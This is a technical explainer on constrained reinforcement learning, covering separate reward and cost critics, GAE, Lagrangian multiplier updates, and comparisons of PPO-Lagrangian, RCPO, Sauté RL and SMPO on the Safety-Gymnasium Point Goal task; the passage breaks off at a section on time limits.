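# Reward and Cost Critics in Constrained Reinforcement Learning: Design, Training and Stability

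## Background: rewards, costs, critics and one on-policy update

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost under a set limit. For a delivery robot, the reward might be progress towards its destination and the cost might be time spent in dangerous places. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward, so a designer who wants safe behaviour has to include a penalty in it and guess the penalty's size before training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may stop the agent from learning anything. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the same work, illustrates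 the constrained approach with a self-driving car that is fined for every collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

Most algorithms for this problem train a policy, which chooses the actions, and two critic networks, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.

### The constrained Markov decision process

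The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step t the agent observes a state sₜ and its policy π draws an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ, a cost cₜ and the next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward under the policy and J_C(π) for the expected total cost. The problem is:

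maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. A policy that stays within this limit is called feasible. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain the methods.

J_C is an average over episodes, so a feasible policy can still have some episodes whose total cost is far above the limit. Ray and colleagues list stricter constraints, such as a cap on the probability of a high total cost or a separate limit in every state, but their experiments use the average.

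"Total" also has two meanings in this literature. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines both the reward and cost totals with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so each later step counts for less. Ray and colleagues add up an episode's costs without discounting. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but only about 2.5 with γ = 0.99.

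The running example comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots that Ji and colleagues built as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. A small robot called Point moves on a flat surface towards a goal. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation of the task, the robot earns reward at each step in proportion to how much closer it has come, plus a bonus when it arrives, and the goal then moves to a new place. At level 1 the surface also holds eight hazards, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The hazards are circles on the ground that do not block the robot, so the quickest route often runs through them. The example keeps Safety Gym's default cost, which is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the usual limit of d = 25. A feasible policy is therefore in hazards for at most 2.5% of its steps on average.

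When Ji and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on this task with no constraint, it reached a return of 26.32 at a cost of 48.20, nearly twice the limit. Safety-Gymnasium provides the reward and the cost to the learning algorithm as two separate values at every step, and the algorithm determines how to use them.

### Value functions, advantages and the case for a critic

The definitions that follow are the same for both signals, so let xₜ stand for either rₜ or cₜ. The value function gives the expected discounted total of the signal from a state onwards, provided that the agent follows its current policy:

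V_X(s) = E[ xₜ + γxₜ₊₁ + γ²xₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s ]

A critic is a network trained to approximate this function, V_R for reward or V_C for cost. Fixing the first action as well as the state gives the action-value function Q_X(s, a), and the difference between the two is the advantage:

A_X(s, a) = Q_X(s, a) − V_X(s)

The advantage measures how much more reward or cost an action brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A positive A_R is therefore desirable and a positive A_C undesirable.

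A policy can be trained without a critic. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ along an estimated gradient, an average of terms of the form Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where Ψₜ is a score for the action. The total reward of the episode can serve as this score. The resulting estimate is unbiased, so averaging over enough episodes gives the right gradient, but it is extremely noisy because a left turn at step 500 is credited with goals the robot reached at step 20 and with whatever happens at step 900. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this noise gets worse as episodes get longer.

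Counting only the rewards or costs that come after the action removes some of the noise. Subtracting V_X(s) removes more, because it takes out the part of the total that comes from the robot starting in a good or bad state. The subtraction does not change the expected gradient, because the baseline depends only on the state and ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. The result is an estimate of the advantage, and the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. Schulman and colleagues also tested this on a simulated biped learning to stand up from the floor, where a critic always beat a baseline that depended only on the time step.

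The simplest way to get an advantage out of a critic is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δₜ = xₜ + γV_X(sₜ₊₁) − V_X(sₜ)

Suppose the cost critic predicts 2.0 from the robot's current state. The robot turns into a hazard and incurs a cost of 1, and the critic predicts 3.0 from the new state. Then δₜ = 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.97, so the turn looks about two unsafe steps worse than usual. With a perfect critic, the TD error equals the advantage on average. An inaccurate critic makes it biased. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because more data can compensate for variance, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

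Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method of their paper, adds up the TD errors of later steps with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ_GAE)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ_GAE)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ_GAE lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier λ below. At λ_GAE = 0, the estimate is just the first TD error, which has low variance but is fully exposed to the critic's errors. At λ_GAE = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the observed discounted total minus V_X(sₜ). Even large critic errors then add no bias, but the estimate is much noisier.

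In their locomotion experiments, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. Ji and colleagues use λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 for both reward and cost. With these values, the weights fade over roughly 17 steps (1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95)), so events much later than that in a 1,000-step episode affect the advantage estimate mainly through the critic's predictions.

### Keeping the policy update small

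An on-policy update uses data that the current policy has just gathered. Because those data describe only that policy, the advantages become unreliable once the policy changes too much. Two algorithms dominate the work on constrained problems. Both increase the average of the advantage times a ratio, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, but they use different methods to keep the policy change small.

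Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises the objective subject to an explicit limit on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Solving this problem exactly would take too much computation, so TRPO solves an approximation that treats the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic near the current policy. Unlike the raw gradient, the resulting update direction accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. Computing it takes more work than a plain gradient step. Ji and colleagues run 15 iterations of a conjugate-gradient solver for each update, with a KL limit of 0.01.

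Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect from ordinary gradient steps by clipping the objective. With the common clip value of 0.2, an action with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio rises above 1.2, and an action with a negative advantage contributes none once its ratio falls below 0.8. Gradient steps driven by other actions can still push the ratio past these limits, so many implementations also monitor the KL divergence and stop the round of updates early when it grows too large. Ray and colleagues rely on early stopping, and Ji and colleagues set a KL target of 0.02 for up to 40 passes.

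### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Neither TRPO nor PPO has any place for a cost limit. The usual way to add one is the Lagrangian, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The policy maximises L while the multiplier λ minimises it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and a growing λ can push L down without end, so no such policy can be the answer. If a policy has slack, the best λ is zero and L is simply J_R. Training cannot solve this game exactly. It alternates small steps instead, and for the multiplier the step is:

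λ ← max( λ + η(J_C − d), 0 )

where η is a step size and J_C is the average cost of recent episodes. With η = 0.035 and an episode cost of 48.2, the rule adds about 0.81 to λ. Not every implementation applies it so literally. Ji and colleagues pass the same excess to Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so their first step moves λ by about 0.035 whether the excess is large or small.

λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above d and starts to fall only after the cost drops below d. By then the penalty may be far too high. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as integral control, in which a controller reacts to accumulated error, and such controllers are prone to overshoot. Ji and colleagues report from experience that a high learning rate for λ makes training oscillate, while a low one slows convergence.

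Even so, the plain method does quite well. Ray and colleagues ran it on 18 Safety Gym environments with three random seeds each. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier cut the average excess over the limit to 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, but kept only 24% of the return. The TRPO version did slightly better on both measures, at 1.8% and 33%.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

OmniSafe is an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists the function calls of its PPO-Lagrangian in order, and with the settings of its example for the Goal task one iteration goes like this:

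1. The current policy runs for 20,000 steps, which makes 20 full episodes. The program stores every state, action, reward and cost.
2. GAE produces two sets of advantages from this batch, one from the rewards and V_R, the other from the costs and V_C.
3. The multiplier moves up or down according to the average episode cost. This is a measured figure, not a critic's prediction.
4. PPO updates the policy on a single combined advantage, in which λ sets the weight of cost against reward.
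5. The program refits the cost critic and then the reward critic to the new data. It then discards the batch and starts again, 500 times over in a run of ten million steps.

The advantages have to be computed with the critics as they were before the refit. Schulman and colleagues point out that if a critic were fitted perfectly to the new batch before the advantages were computed, every TD error would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. Once the advantages are stored, it makes little difference whether the policy or the critics are updated first, at least when they are separate networks.

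The explanatory text in OmniSafe's documentation puts the update of the multiplier λ after all the policy steps, which contradicts the list of calls. OmniSafe's source code matches the list and updates λ first, so the policy step already uses the new penalty. If λ were updated last, the penalty would lag one batch behind.

Libraries also differ in larger ways. FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, gives its PPO-Lagrangian a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) multiplier, which also reacts to the current size of the excess and to how fast the cost is changing. Two programs with the same name can therefore run different algorithms. Ji and colleagues compared their own PPO-Lagrangian with OpenAI's earlier implementation on the Point robot's Goal task, using the same limit of 25. Their implementation ended 50% over the limit with 47% of unconstrained PPO's return, while OpenAI's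 stayed 23% under the limit with 66% of that return. Ten evaluation runs and a few seeds are weak evidence for ranking the two, but the gap is large enough to justify examining how each implementation works.

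## Why reward and cost get separate value functions

PPO-Lagrangian computes reward and cost advantages with separate critics, then combines them into one number before updating the policy. It could instead subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and train a single critic on the result, which would take one fewer network. The single critic gives the same policy gradient as the pair if λ stays fixed, reward and cost use the same discount factor, and all the critics are exact.

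### When one critic is enough

Hold the policy and λ fixed. The value function of the penalised reward is:

V_λ(s) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ(rₜ₊ₖ − λcₜ₊ₖ) | sₜ = s ]

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and λ is a constant that can move outside, so:

V_λ(s) = V_R(s) − λV_C(s)

Fixing the first action as well gives Q_λ = Q_R − λQ_C, and subtracting the value from the action-value gives A_λ = A_R − λA_C. The policy gradient is an average of A_λ ∇ log π, so it is the same whether the weighted cost is subtracted before or after the critics. The Lagrangian also contains the term λd, which drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the actions.

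Real critics have errors, so whether the equality still holds depends on how they are trained. It holds for critics that are weighted sums of the same fixed features, fitted by least squares. Such a fit is linear in the training targets, so fitting the combined targets gives the same result as fitting reward and cost separately and then combining the fits. The equality isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because one network trained on the combination will make different errors from two networks trained separately.

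Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) used this identity to build the RCPO algorithm in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) still uses this design, with several constraints. Its algorithm weights each cost's excess over its limit by that cost's multiplier, subtracts these terms from the reward, and learns one value function for the result.

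### A moving multiplier means a moving target

In practice λ changes after every batch. Suppose that in some state V_R = 30 and V_C = 20. With λ = 1, a penalised single critic should output 30 − 20 = 10. If λ then rises to 1.5, the correct output is 30 − 30 = 0. The policy and its expected rewards and costs have not changed, but the critic's prediction is now off by 10. With separate critics, neither needs retraining, because the program multiplies the same V_C by 1.5 instead of 1.

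The outdated prediction gets into the advantages. Write V̂ for the critic's output and e(s) = V̂(s) − V_λ(s) for its error at the new λ. The program then computes this TD error:

rₜ − λcₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) = δₜ + γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ)

Here δₜ is the TD error of an exact critic. If the critic was exact before λ rose by Δλ, its error after the rise is e(s) = Δλ · V_C(s), which is 10 in the example.

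The term −e(sₜ) is the same for every action the robot could take in state sₜ. Like any baseline, it can add noise but cannot change the average gradient. The term γe(sₜ₊₁) biases the gradient because it depends on where the action leads. Suppose a left turn leads to a state with V_C = 22 and a right turn to one with V_C = 18. At λ = 1.5, the difference in future cost should count 1.5 × 0.99 × 4 = 5.94 against the left turn. The outdated critic still weights future costs by λ = 1, so the left turn loses only 3.96, a third less than it should. The critic therefore penalizes future costs too little just after λ rises and too much just after it falls.

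GAE adds up these errors over later steps, and most of them cancel:

Σₖ (γλ_GAE)ᵏ [γe(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁) − e(sₜ₊ₖ)] = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ_GAE) Σₖ (γλ_GAE)ᵏ e(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁)

At λ_GAE = 1, the sum on the right disappears and only the harmless −e(sₜ) remains. Monte Carlo advantages are therefore unbiased even with a badly outdated critic, provided that the program does not use a critic prediction at the end of the episode. At the usual λ_GAE = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the errors of later states have a combined weight of 0.83. The resulting bias is spread over many states instead of coming from the next one alone.

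The faster λ changes, the more this matters. For the unconstrained policy that Ji and colleagues trained on the Goal task, V_R is about 2.6 and V_C about 4.8 if reward and cost arrive at steady rates. Their first Adam step changes λ by about 0.035, which shifts the single critic's target by only 0.17, and refitting the critic on the next batch could probably correct for most of that. A plain gradient step would change λ by 0.81 and shift the target by 3.9, which is more than V_R itself.

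A program with one critic can also avoid the mismatch by computing each batch's advantages with the λ that the critic last trained on, but the penalty then lags one batch behind. The program can instead give the critic λ as an extra input. Tessler and colleagues write their critic as a function of λ and the state, but the networks they describe take only the state.

The paper's own answer is timescale separation, in which the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The convergence proof assumes that the ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one shrinks towards zero, so that λ is effectively constant while the critic learns. The robot experiments only partly follow this ordering. The learning rate is 0.0000005 for λ, 0.0003 for the policy and 0.00015 for the critic, so λ is slowest, but the critic's nominal rate is half the policy's instead of higher. Learning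 rates for different losses are not directly comparable, but the proof still does not describe these runs exactly.

Besides simplifying the program, RCPO can handle constraints that no critic can learn directly, such as a limit on the probability of crashing. It does this by updating λ from the measured value of the real constraint and training the critic on a discounted per-step guiding penalty. The policy reaches a feasible solution if every local minimum of the guiding penalty also satisfies the real constraint. This approach doesn't require a single critic, though. A separate cost critic could learn the guiding penalty just as well, and PPO-Lagrangian already updates λ from measured costs.

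Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on a grid world, where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and on six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average motor torque. In the grid world, RCPO converged faster and with less variance than a Lagrangian method without a critic. On the robots, its final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, with three of the six slightly above the limit. The robot experiments compared RCPO with fixed penalties. These results are evidence for using a critic and for adapting λ, but they don't show whether two critics would have done better.

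### Reasons that remain when λ is fixed

Some algorithms need the gradient of the cost by itself. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to Lagrangian methods because every new λ amounts to a new reinforcement learning problem with a different reward. Their algorithm has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. At each iteration it builds two quadratic approximations around the current policy parameters, one for the reward objective and one for the cost:

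D̃(θ) = D + ∇D · (θ − θₖ) + τ‖θ − θₖ‖²

D is the estimated cost at the current parameters θₖ, and τ is a positive constant that makes the approximation curve upwards. The algorithm averages these approximations with those of earlier iterations, then solves the resulting small constrained problem. If no parameters satisfy the approximate constraint, it minimises the violation alone, without the reward. Both cases require the gradient of the cost alone, ∇D. A penalised critic gives only the gradient of J_R − λJ_C, from which the separate reward and cost gradients cannot be recovered. The actor-critic version by Yu and colleagues therefore trains two critics, each with its own TD error. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which adds a cost constraint to TRPO's update, needs the separate cost gradient for the same reason.

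The identity V_λ = V_R − λV_C also assumes that reward and cost share a discount factor. If they don't, a single critic has no one-step recursion to learn from, but separate critics can each use their own discount factor.

With several constraints, each has its own limit and multiplier, and changing any of them moves the single critic's target. Safety Gym provides a separate cost signal for each kind of unsafe object, so a designer could set one limit for entering hazards and another for touching fragile vases. In their benchmark, however, Ray and colleagues combined all the costs into a single constraint. Separation has a drawback here too, because each extra constraint requires another value function, while a penalised critic stays the same size.

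*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) does split the cost. It trains a simulated four-legged robot, Minitaur, to keep up a minimum speed while using little power, and it learns separate values for speed, power use and the penalty when a leg hits the body. Separate value functions do not require separate networks, because one network with several outputs can produce all of these values. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it reuses old data, and it constrains the reward instead of the cost, but the same linearity argument applies.

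Bohez and colleagues also let the multiplier λ vary from state to state, which a single penalised critic cannot reproduce. They multiply the whole predicted return by the current state's multiplier. A critic trained on a penalised reward would instead weight each future step by the multiplier of the state reached at that step, so λ could not be factored out of the expectation. In the Minitaur experiment, the robot swung widely between walking too slowly and too fast with a single multiplier. With a state-dependent multiplier, it followed the target speed more closely and used slightly less power.

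Separate predictions are also easier to inspect. In another experiment by Bohez and colleagues, a real robot arm had to move a cube to a target while a camera kept the cube in view 95% of the time. In their plots, the predicted visibility rose first and reached its required level after about 200 training steps. The value for reaching the target started to climb only after that, and it levelled off after about 2,500 steps. Over the same period, the weighting went from almost entirely visibility to about 80% reaching and 20% visibility. A single curve for the weighted sum would have mixed progress on the task with these changes in the weights. Similarly, a penalised value may fall because the policy got worse or because λ went up.

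### The argument for separate specifications

Ray and colleagues argue instead from how people state what they want. Safety engineers identify hazards and keep a system away from them. A designer can write such a requirement as "at most 25 unsafe steps" but cannot work out the matching penalty weight before training. A fixed weight also does not enforce the requirement during training, even if the final policy turns out to be safe.

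Experiments with fixed penalties support the first point. In Tessler and colleagues' torque experiments, a penalty weight of 0.1 brought the simulated Ant robot to 16.6% torque, well within the limit, with a reward of 1,012. The same weight left the Swimmer robot above the limit, at 32.8%. The HalfCheetah robot met the limit with this weight, but its reward fell from 2,990 without a penalty to −0.4, so it learned practically nothing useful. Bohez and colleagues found the same problem on a single robot, Minitaur. With the largest of four weights, it stood still at every target speed. With the smallest, it exceeded a target of 0.5 metres per second by 0.26, at a power penalty of 808 watts. With the adaptive multiplier, it exceeded the target by 0.05, at 143 watts.

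Ray and colleagues also argue for constraints over multi-objective methods, which trade off several goals. A safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. The limit d specifies this point directly, and multi-objective methods have no standard equivalent.

One objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there makes the agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward does. Constraints would then only move the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) into the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture, without experiments, that learned costs will transfer better between tasks. For example, a cost for hitting a person still applies when an agent switches to assembling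 a different product, though the reward for assembling the first product may be useless.

These arguments support separate reward and cost signals and an explicit limit, but by themselves they don't support separate critics. RCPO receives reward and cost separately and adjusts λ until the measured cost meets the designer's limit, yet it trains only one critic. The transfer conjecture doesn't support separate critics either, because a cost critic predicts the future cost of one particular policy. A cost function may carry over to a new task, but its critic would need retraining.

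### Alternatives to the usual pair

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) removes the constraint by changing the environment. It adds the remaining share of the cost budget to the state. In the running example, this share starts at 1 and falls by 0.04 with each unsafe step. The agent receives its normal reward until the share drops below zero, then a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode. Any ordinary algorithm can then train one value function on the extended state, with no multiplier to change its target.

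The requirement is also stricter because it applies to every episode, not only to the average. In theory, an infinite penalty prevents violations with probability one, if some policy can avoid them. Training needs a finite penalty, and its size matters. On a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some of them back. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

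Without the budget in the state, the double-pendulum policy left much of its budget unused and did far worse at the task. A position that is safe with plenty of budget left may be unsafe with none, and a value function that does not receive the budget has to average the two cases. On a simpler pendulum task, leaving out the budget did little harm because all episodes started in nearly the same position and used up their budgets in similar ways.

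A policy trained this way can also work with different limits. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on limits drawn at random from 5 to 100, then set the limit to 40, 60 or 80 at test time, and the policies stayed within it. A Lagrangian method normally needs more training for a new limit. The state grows by one number per constraint, however, and the paper does not cover several constraints at once. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

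A second approach treats a violation as the end of the episode. The agent loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards, so the reward critic determines the size of the penalty. Constraints-as-terminations methods use a softer rule, in which a violation cuts off future reward with a probability p that grows with the size of the violation. The critic's target becomes r + (1 − p)γV_R(s′), so the violation lowers the target by pγV_R(s′). This approach needs neither λ nor a cost critic, but it requires future reward to be positive. If V_R(s′) is negative, ending the episode improves the return, and the agent learns to violate the constraint. If the episode really stops, the agent also gets no practice in recovering from a violation.

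OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, has results for a hard version of this idea and for Sauté RL, RCPO and the Lagrangian methods. These are its averages for the Point robot's Goal task after ten million steps, with a cost limit of 25. Level 2 has more hazards than level 1 and adds fragile vases.

| Algorithm | Reward, level 1 | Cost, level 1 | Reward, level 2 | Cost, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
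| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.96 | 25.80 | 1.98 | 41.20 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.51 | 22.98 | 4.64 | 26.00 |
| RCPO | 15.27 | 30.56 | 2.17 | 33.82 |
| PPO with Sauté | 7.06 | 20.04 | 0.84 | 14.06 |
| TRPO with Sauté | 16.18 | 29.94 | 1.64 | 19.00 |
| PPO with early termination | 16.03 | 19.17 | 6.09 | 25.00 |
| TRPO with early termination | 16.31 | 22.10 | 8.62 | 25.00 |

On level 2, early termination earns the highest rewards, with a cost exactly at the limit. The reported spread of that cost is zero, which suggests that the method met the limit by stopping the robot in every evaluation episode once the cost budget was used up. That may be acceptable for a robot that can stop safely at any moment, but it doesn't show that the robot can finish 1,000 steps within the limit.

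Sauté RL does not meet its theoretical guarantee here. The TRPO version exceeds the cost limit of 25 on level 1 even on average. The PPO version has an average cost of 20.04 with a standard deviation of 21.91. Some of its results must have exceeded the limit, because the standard deviation could be at most about 10 if they all lay between 0 and 25. The method is much more consistent on the suite's running tasks, where the cost comes from moving too fast. On HalfCheetah, the PPO version's cost was 16.20 with a spread of 0.60.

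**Using the cost critic to reshape the reward.** Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, keep a cost critic but have no multiplier. Their algorithm, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), adds the cost so far in the episode to the critic's prediction of the cost still to come. Call this total C. The algorithm then multiplies the reward by a weight:

f(C) = bᵈ/(bᵈ − 1) × (1 − b^(C − d))

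With b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is close to 1 for most of the range, then falls to 0.67 at C = 24, 0 at C = 25 and −8 at C = 27. The policy gradient also includes a term for how the policy affects the predicted cost. When Zhang and Guo removed this term, reward rose much more slowly. They also start training with twice the real limit and lower it over the first 50 epochs, because early cost predictions are unreliable and would suppress the reward too soon.

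SMPO kept costs close to the limit in six Safety Gym environments, with three runs in each, and achieved a higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all six. The comparison did not include TRPO-Lagrangian, which had done better than PPO-Lagrangian in the benchmark by Ray and colleagues.

The formula assumes that rewards are positive, a weakness the paper does not discuss. In the Goal task, the robot gets a negative reward when it moves away from the goal. Once the estimated total is over the limit, the weight is negative and makes this reward positive, so SMPO rewards the robot for moving away from the goal. The weights also become very large, with f at about −59,000 when the total is ten unsafe steps over the limit.

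The cost critic's loss includes 0.1 times the squared prediction, which pulls every prediction towards zero. A network flexible enough to fit its targets exactly would settle at Q = (c + γQ′)/1.1, where Q′ is the prediction for the next step. With γ = 0.99, this has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, and for a steady cost the prediction is about 9% of the true discounted total. SMPO's results may therefore depend more on the cost already incurred than on the critic's forecast. Zhang and Guo report that training without this term was less stable but ended at a similar level.

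RCPO's critic predicts all future penalties as part of V_R − λV_C. Earlier reward-shaping methods, including RCPO, have been criticised for penalising only the cost incurred so far, but this is not accurate for RCPO.

### The missing comparison

None of these works compares one critic with two under otherwise identical conditions. The single-critic experiments by Tessler and colleagues have no two-critic baseline. Sauté RL and early termination solve a different problem from the Lagrangian methods, and SMPO differs from PPO-Lagrangian in its reward, gradient and schedule for the limit. OmniSafe reports results for RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian side by side, but it groups RCPO with the second-order methods, so the policy updates differ too. The page also does not list how many critics each result used.

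A controlled experiment would change only the critics and keep the policy update, total network size and rule for λ the same. Runs with a fixed λ would show whether one network or two fit the values better. Either could do better. With two critics, the error of the combined prediction is the reward critic's error minus λ times the cost critic's error, so at λ = 10 a cost error of 0.5 shifts the combined prediction by 5. One network trained on the combination does not multiply its errors by λ, but it has to fit targets whose scale grows with λ. Runs with a changing λ would then show how much outdated predictions hurt training. If the derivation above is right, the advantage of two critics should grow with the learning rate of λ and shrink as λ_GAE approaches 1.

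## What each critic is trained to predict

Critics learn by regression. For each state in a batch, the program computes a target, the value the critic should ideally have predicted, and adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the targets. Reward and cost targets are computed with the same formulas. The cost critic is harder to train in practice, partly because the total cost is subject to a limit and partly because many of these tasks rarely produce a cost.

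### Three kinds of target

Let V_old be the critic before the refit, and let xₜ again stand for either reward or cost. The Monte Carlo target is the discounted total that the agent actually collected from that state onwards:

yₜ = xₜ + γxₜ₊₁ + γ²xₜ₊₂ + …

It is correct on average but noisy. The one-step bootstrapped target replaces everything after the first step with a prediction, which reduces the noise but passes on any error in V_old:

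yₜ = xₜ + γV_old(sₜ₊₁)

A compromise is to add the GAE advantage to the old prediction:

yₜ = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)

At λ_GAE = 0 this equals the one-step target, and at λ_GAE = 1 it equals the Monte Carlo target.

In the earlier example, the robot drove into a hazard at a cost of 1, and the cost critic's prediction rose from 2.0 before the turn to 3.0 after it. Suppose the robot then spends one more step in the hazard, at a cost of 1, and one step outside it, at a cost of 0. The critic predicts 2.5 and 1.8 after those steps and is exactly right from then on. The one-step target for the first state is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, the Monte Carlo target is 3.74, and the GAE target with λ_GAE = 0.95 is 3.78. Training on any of the three would raise the prediction of 2.0 substantially.

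Each critic then minimises its own squared error over the N states in the batch:

L_R = (1/N) Σ (V_R(sₜ) − yₜᴿ)²

L_C = (1/N) Σ (V_C(sₜ) − yₜꟲ)²

Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the targets, so a critic trained this way approximates an expected total. The targets stay fixed during the refit, although some programs rescale them first. With the GAE target, yₜ − V_old(sₜ) equals Âₜ, so the loss at the start of a refit is the mean squared advantage.

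OmniSafe's buffer code offers four settings. The "gae" setting uses the GAE target for the critics. "gae-rtg" uses GAE for the policy but trains the critics on Monte Carlo targets, and "plain" combines Monte Carlo targets with one-step advantages. OmniSafe's documentation describes "plain" as unbiased with high variance, which fits its critic targets but not its advantages. The fourth setting, V-trace, corrects for data from a different policy. The on-policy code passes it the same action probabilities for both policies, so it makes no correction and again produces a Monte Carlo target.

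### A discounted prediction and an undiscounted limit

If a policy incurs cost at a steady rate and its total is exactly at the limit of 25, its V_C is only about 2.5, because the critic discounts future costs while the limit applies to the undiscounted total.

If a program compared this output with d = 25, the policy would appear to have used a tenth of its budget. The multiplier would fall to zero, and V_C would reach 25 only when the robot spent a quarter of its time in hazards, which is 250 unsafe steps per episode, or ten times the limit.

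Converting the limit is an obvious remedy. For an episode of T steps with a steady cost, the discounted equivalent is:

d_γ = d × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

which gives 2.5 here. The conversion fails when costs are uneven. If all 25 unsafe steps come at the start of the episode, the discounted total from the initial state is 22.2, and a feasible policy appears to be far over the limit. If the robot is safe for 500 steps and then spends the remaining 500 in hazards, the discounted total is only 0.65, and a terrible policy passes.

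Averaging V_C over all visited states estimates an episode's total cost better than using V_C at the initial state alone, because a cost late in the episode raises the predictions for roughly the 100 steps before it. Multiplying this average by (1 − γ)T = 10 gives a rough estimate of the total, though it still undercounts costs near the start. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't need this estimate because it updates the Lagrange multiplier λ from the measured episode cost.

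The mismatch remains in the policy update even when the cost is measured, because cost advantages are still discounted. A hazard several hundred steps away therefore has almost no influence on the current action, even though it counts in full toward the limit. A larger λ increases the weight of all costs but does not change the weight of distant costs relative to near ones.

Some papers, such as *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), apply the limit d to the discounted cost instead. V_C at the initial states can then be compared directly with d, but a limit of 25 is much looser than it is in Safety Gym.

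*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) goes the other way. It calls the usual discounted approximation problematic for an undiscounted constraint and limits the average cost per step instead, which would be 0.025 in the running example. The critic learns how much more cost than average to expect from a state:

V̄_C(s) = E[ Σₖ (cₜ₊ₖ − c̄) | sₜ = s ]

where c̄ is the policy's long-run average cost. The sum needs no discount, because the influence of the starting state fades and the later differences average out to zero. According to the paper, CPO needs only minor changes to work with such a constraint.

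### Separate discount and GAE settings for cost

With two critics, the discount factor γ and the GAE parameter λ_GAE can each have a separate value for cost. The discount factor determines what the critic should predict, with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. λ_GAE determines how soon the critic's predictions replace observed costs in the advantage. The GAE weights (γλ_GAE)ᵏ add up to 1/(1 − γλ_GAE), which is about 17 steps for the usual values of 0.99 and 0.95. OpenDILab's PPO teaching code defaults to 0.99 and 0.97, which gives about 25 steps. The relative difference in weight grows for later TD errors, and the error 50 steps ahead has a weight of 0.05 with the first pair and 0.13 with the second. A higher λ_GAE for cost therefore makes sense if the cost critic is less reliable than the reward critic, provided the batch is large enough to average out the extra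 noise.

Raising the cost discount alone, to γ = 0.999, extends the cost critic's horizon from 100 to 1,000 steps, which matches the episode length much better. But at λ_GAE = 0.95, the GAE horizon grows only from 17 to 20 steps. Nearly all the additional lookahead therefore has to come from the critic, whose target is now harder to predict.

OmniSafe's documentation lists separate cost settings for the discount factor (cost_gamma) and the GAE parameter λ (lam_c). The buffer code accepts lam_c but uses a single discount factor for both reward and cost, so changing cost_gamma has no effect on the critic targets this buffer computes.

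### Time limits and early termination

The Goal task stops after 1,000 steps, but the robot would keep collecting rewards and costs if the episode continued. When a fall ends the episode, no further reward or cost can follow.

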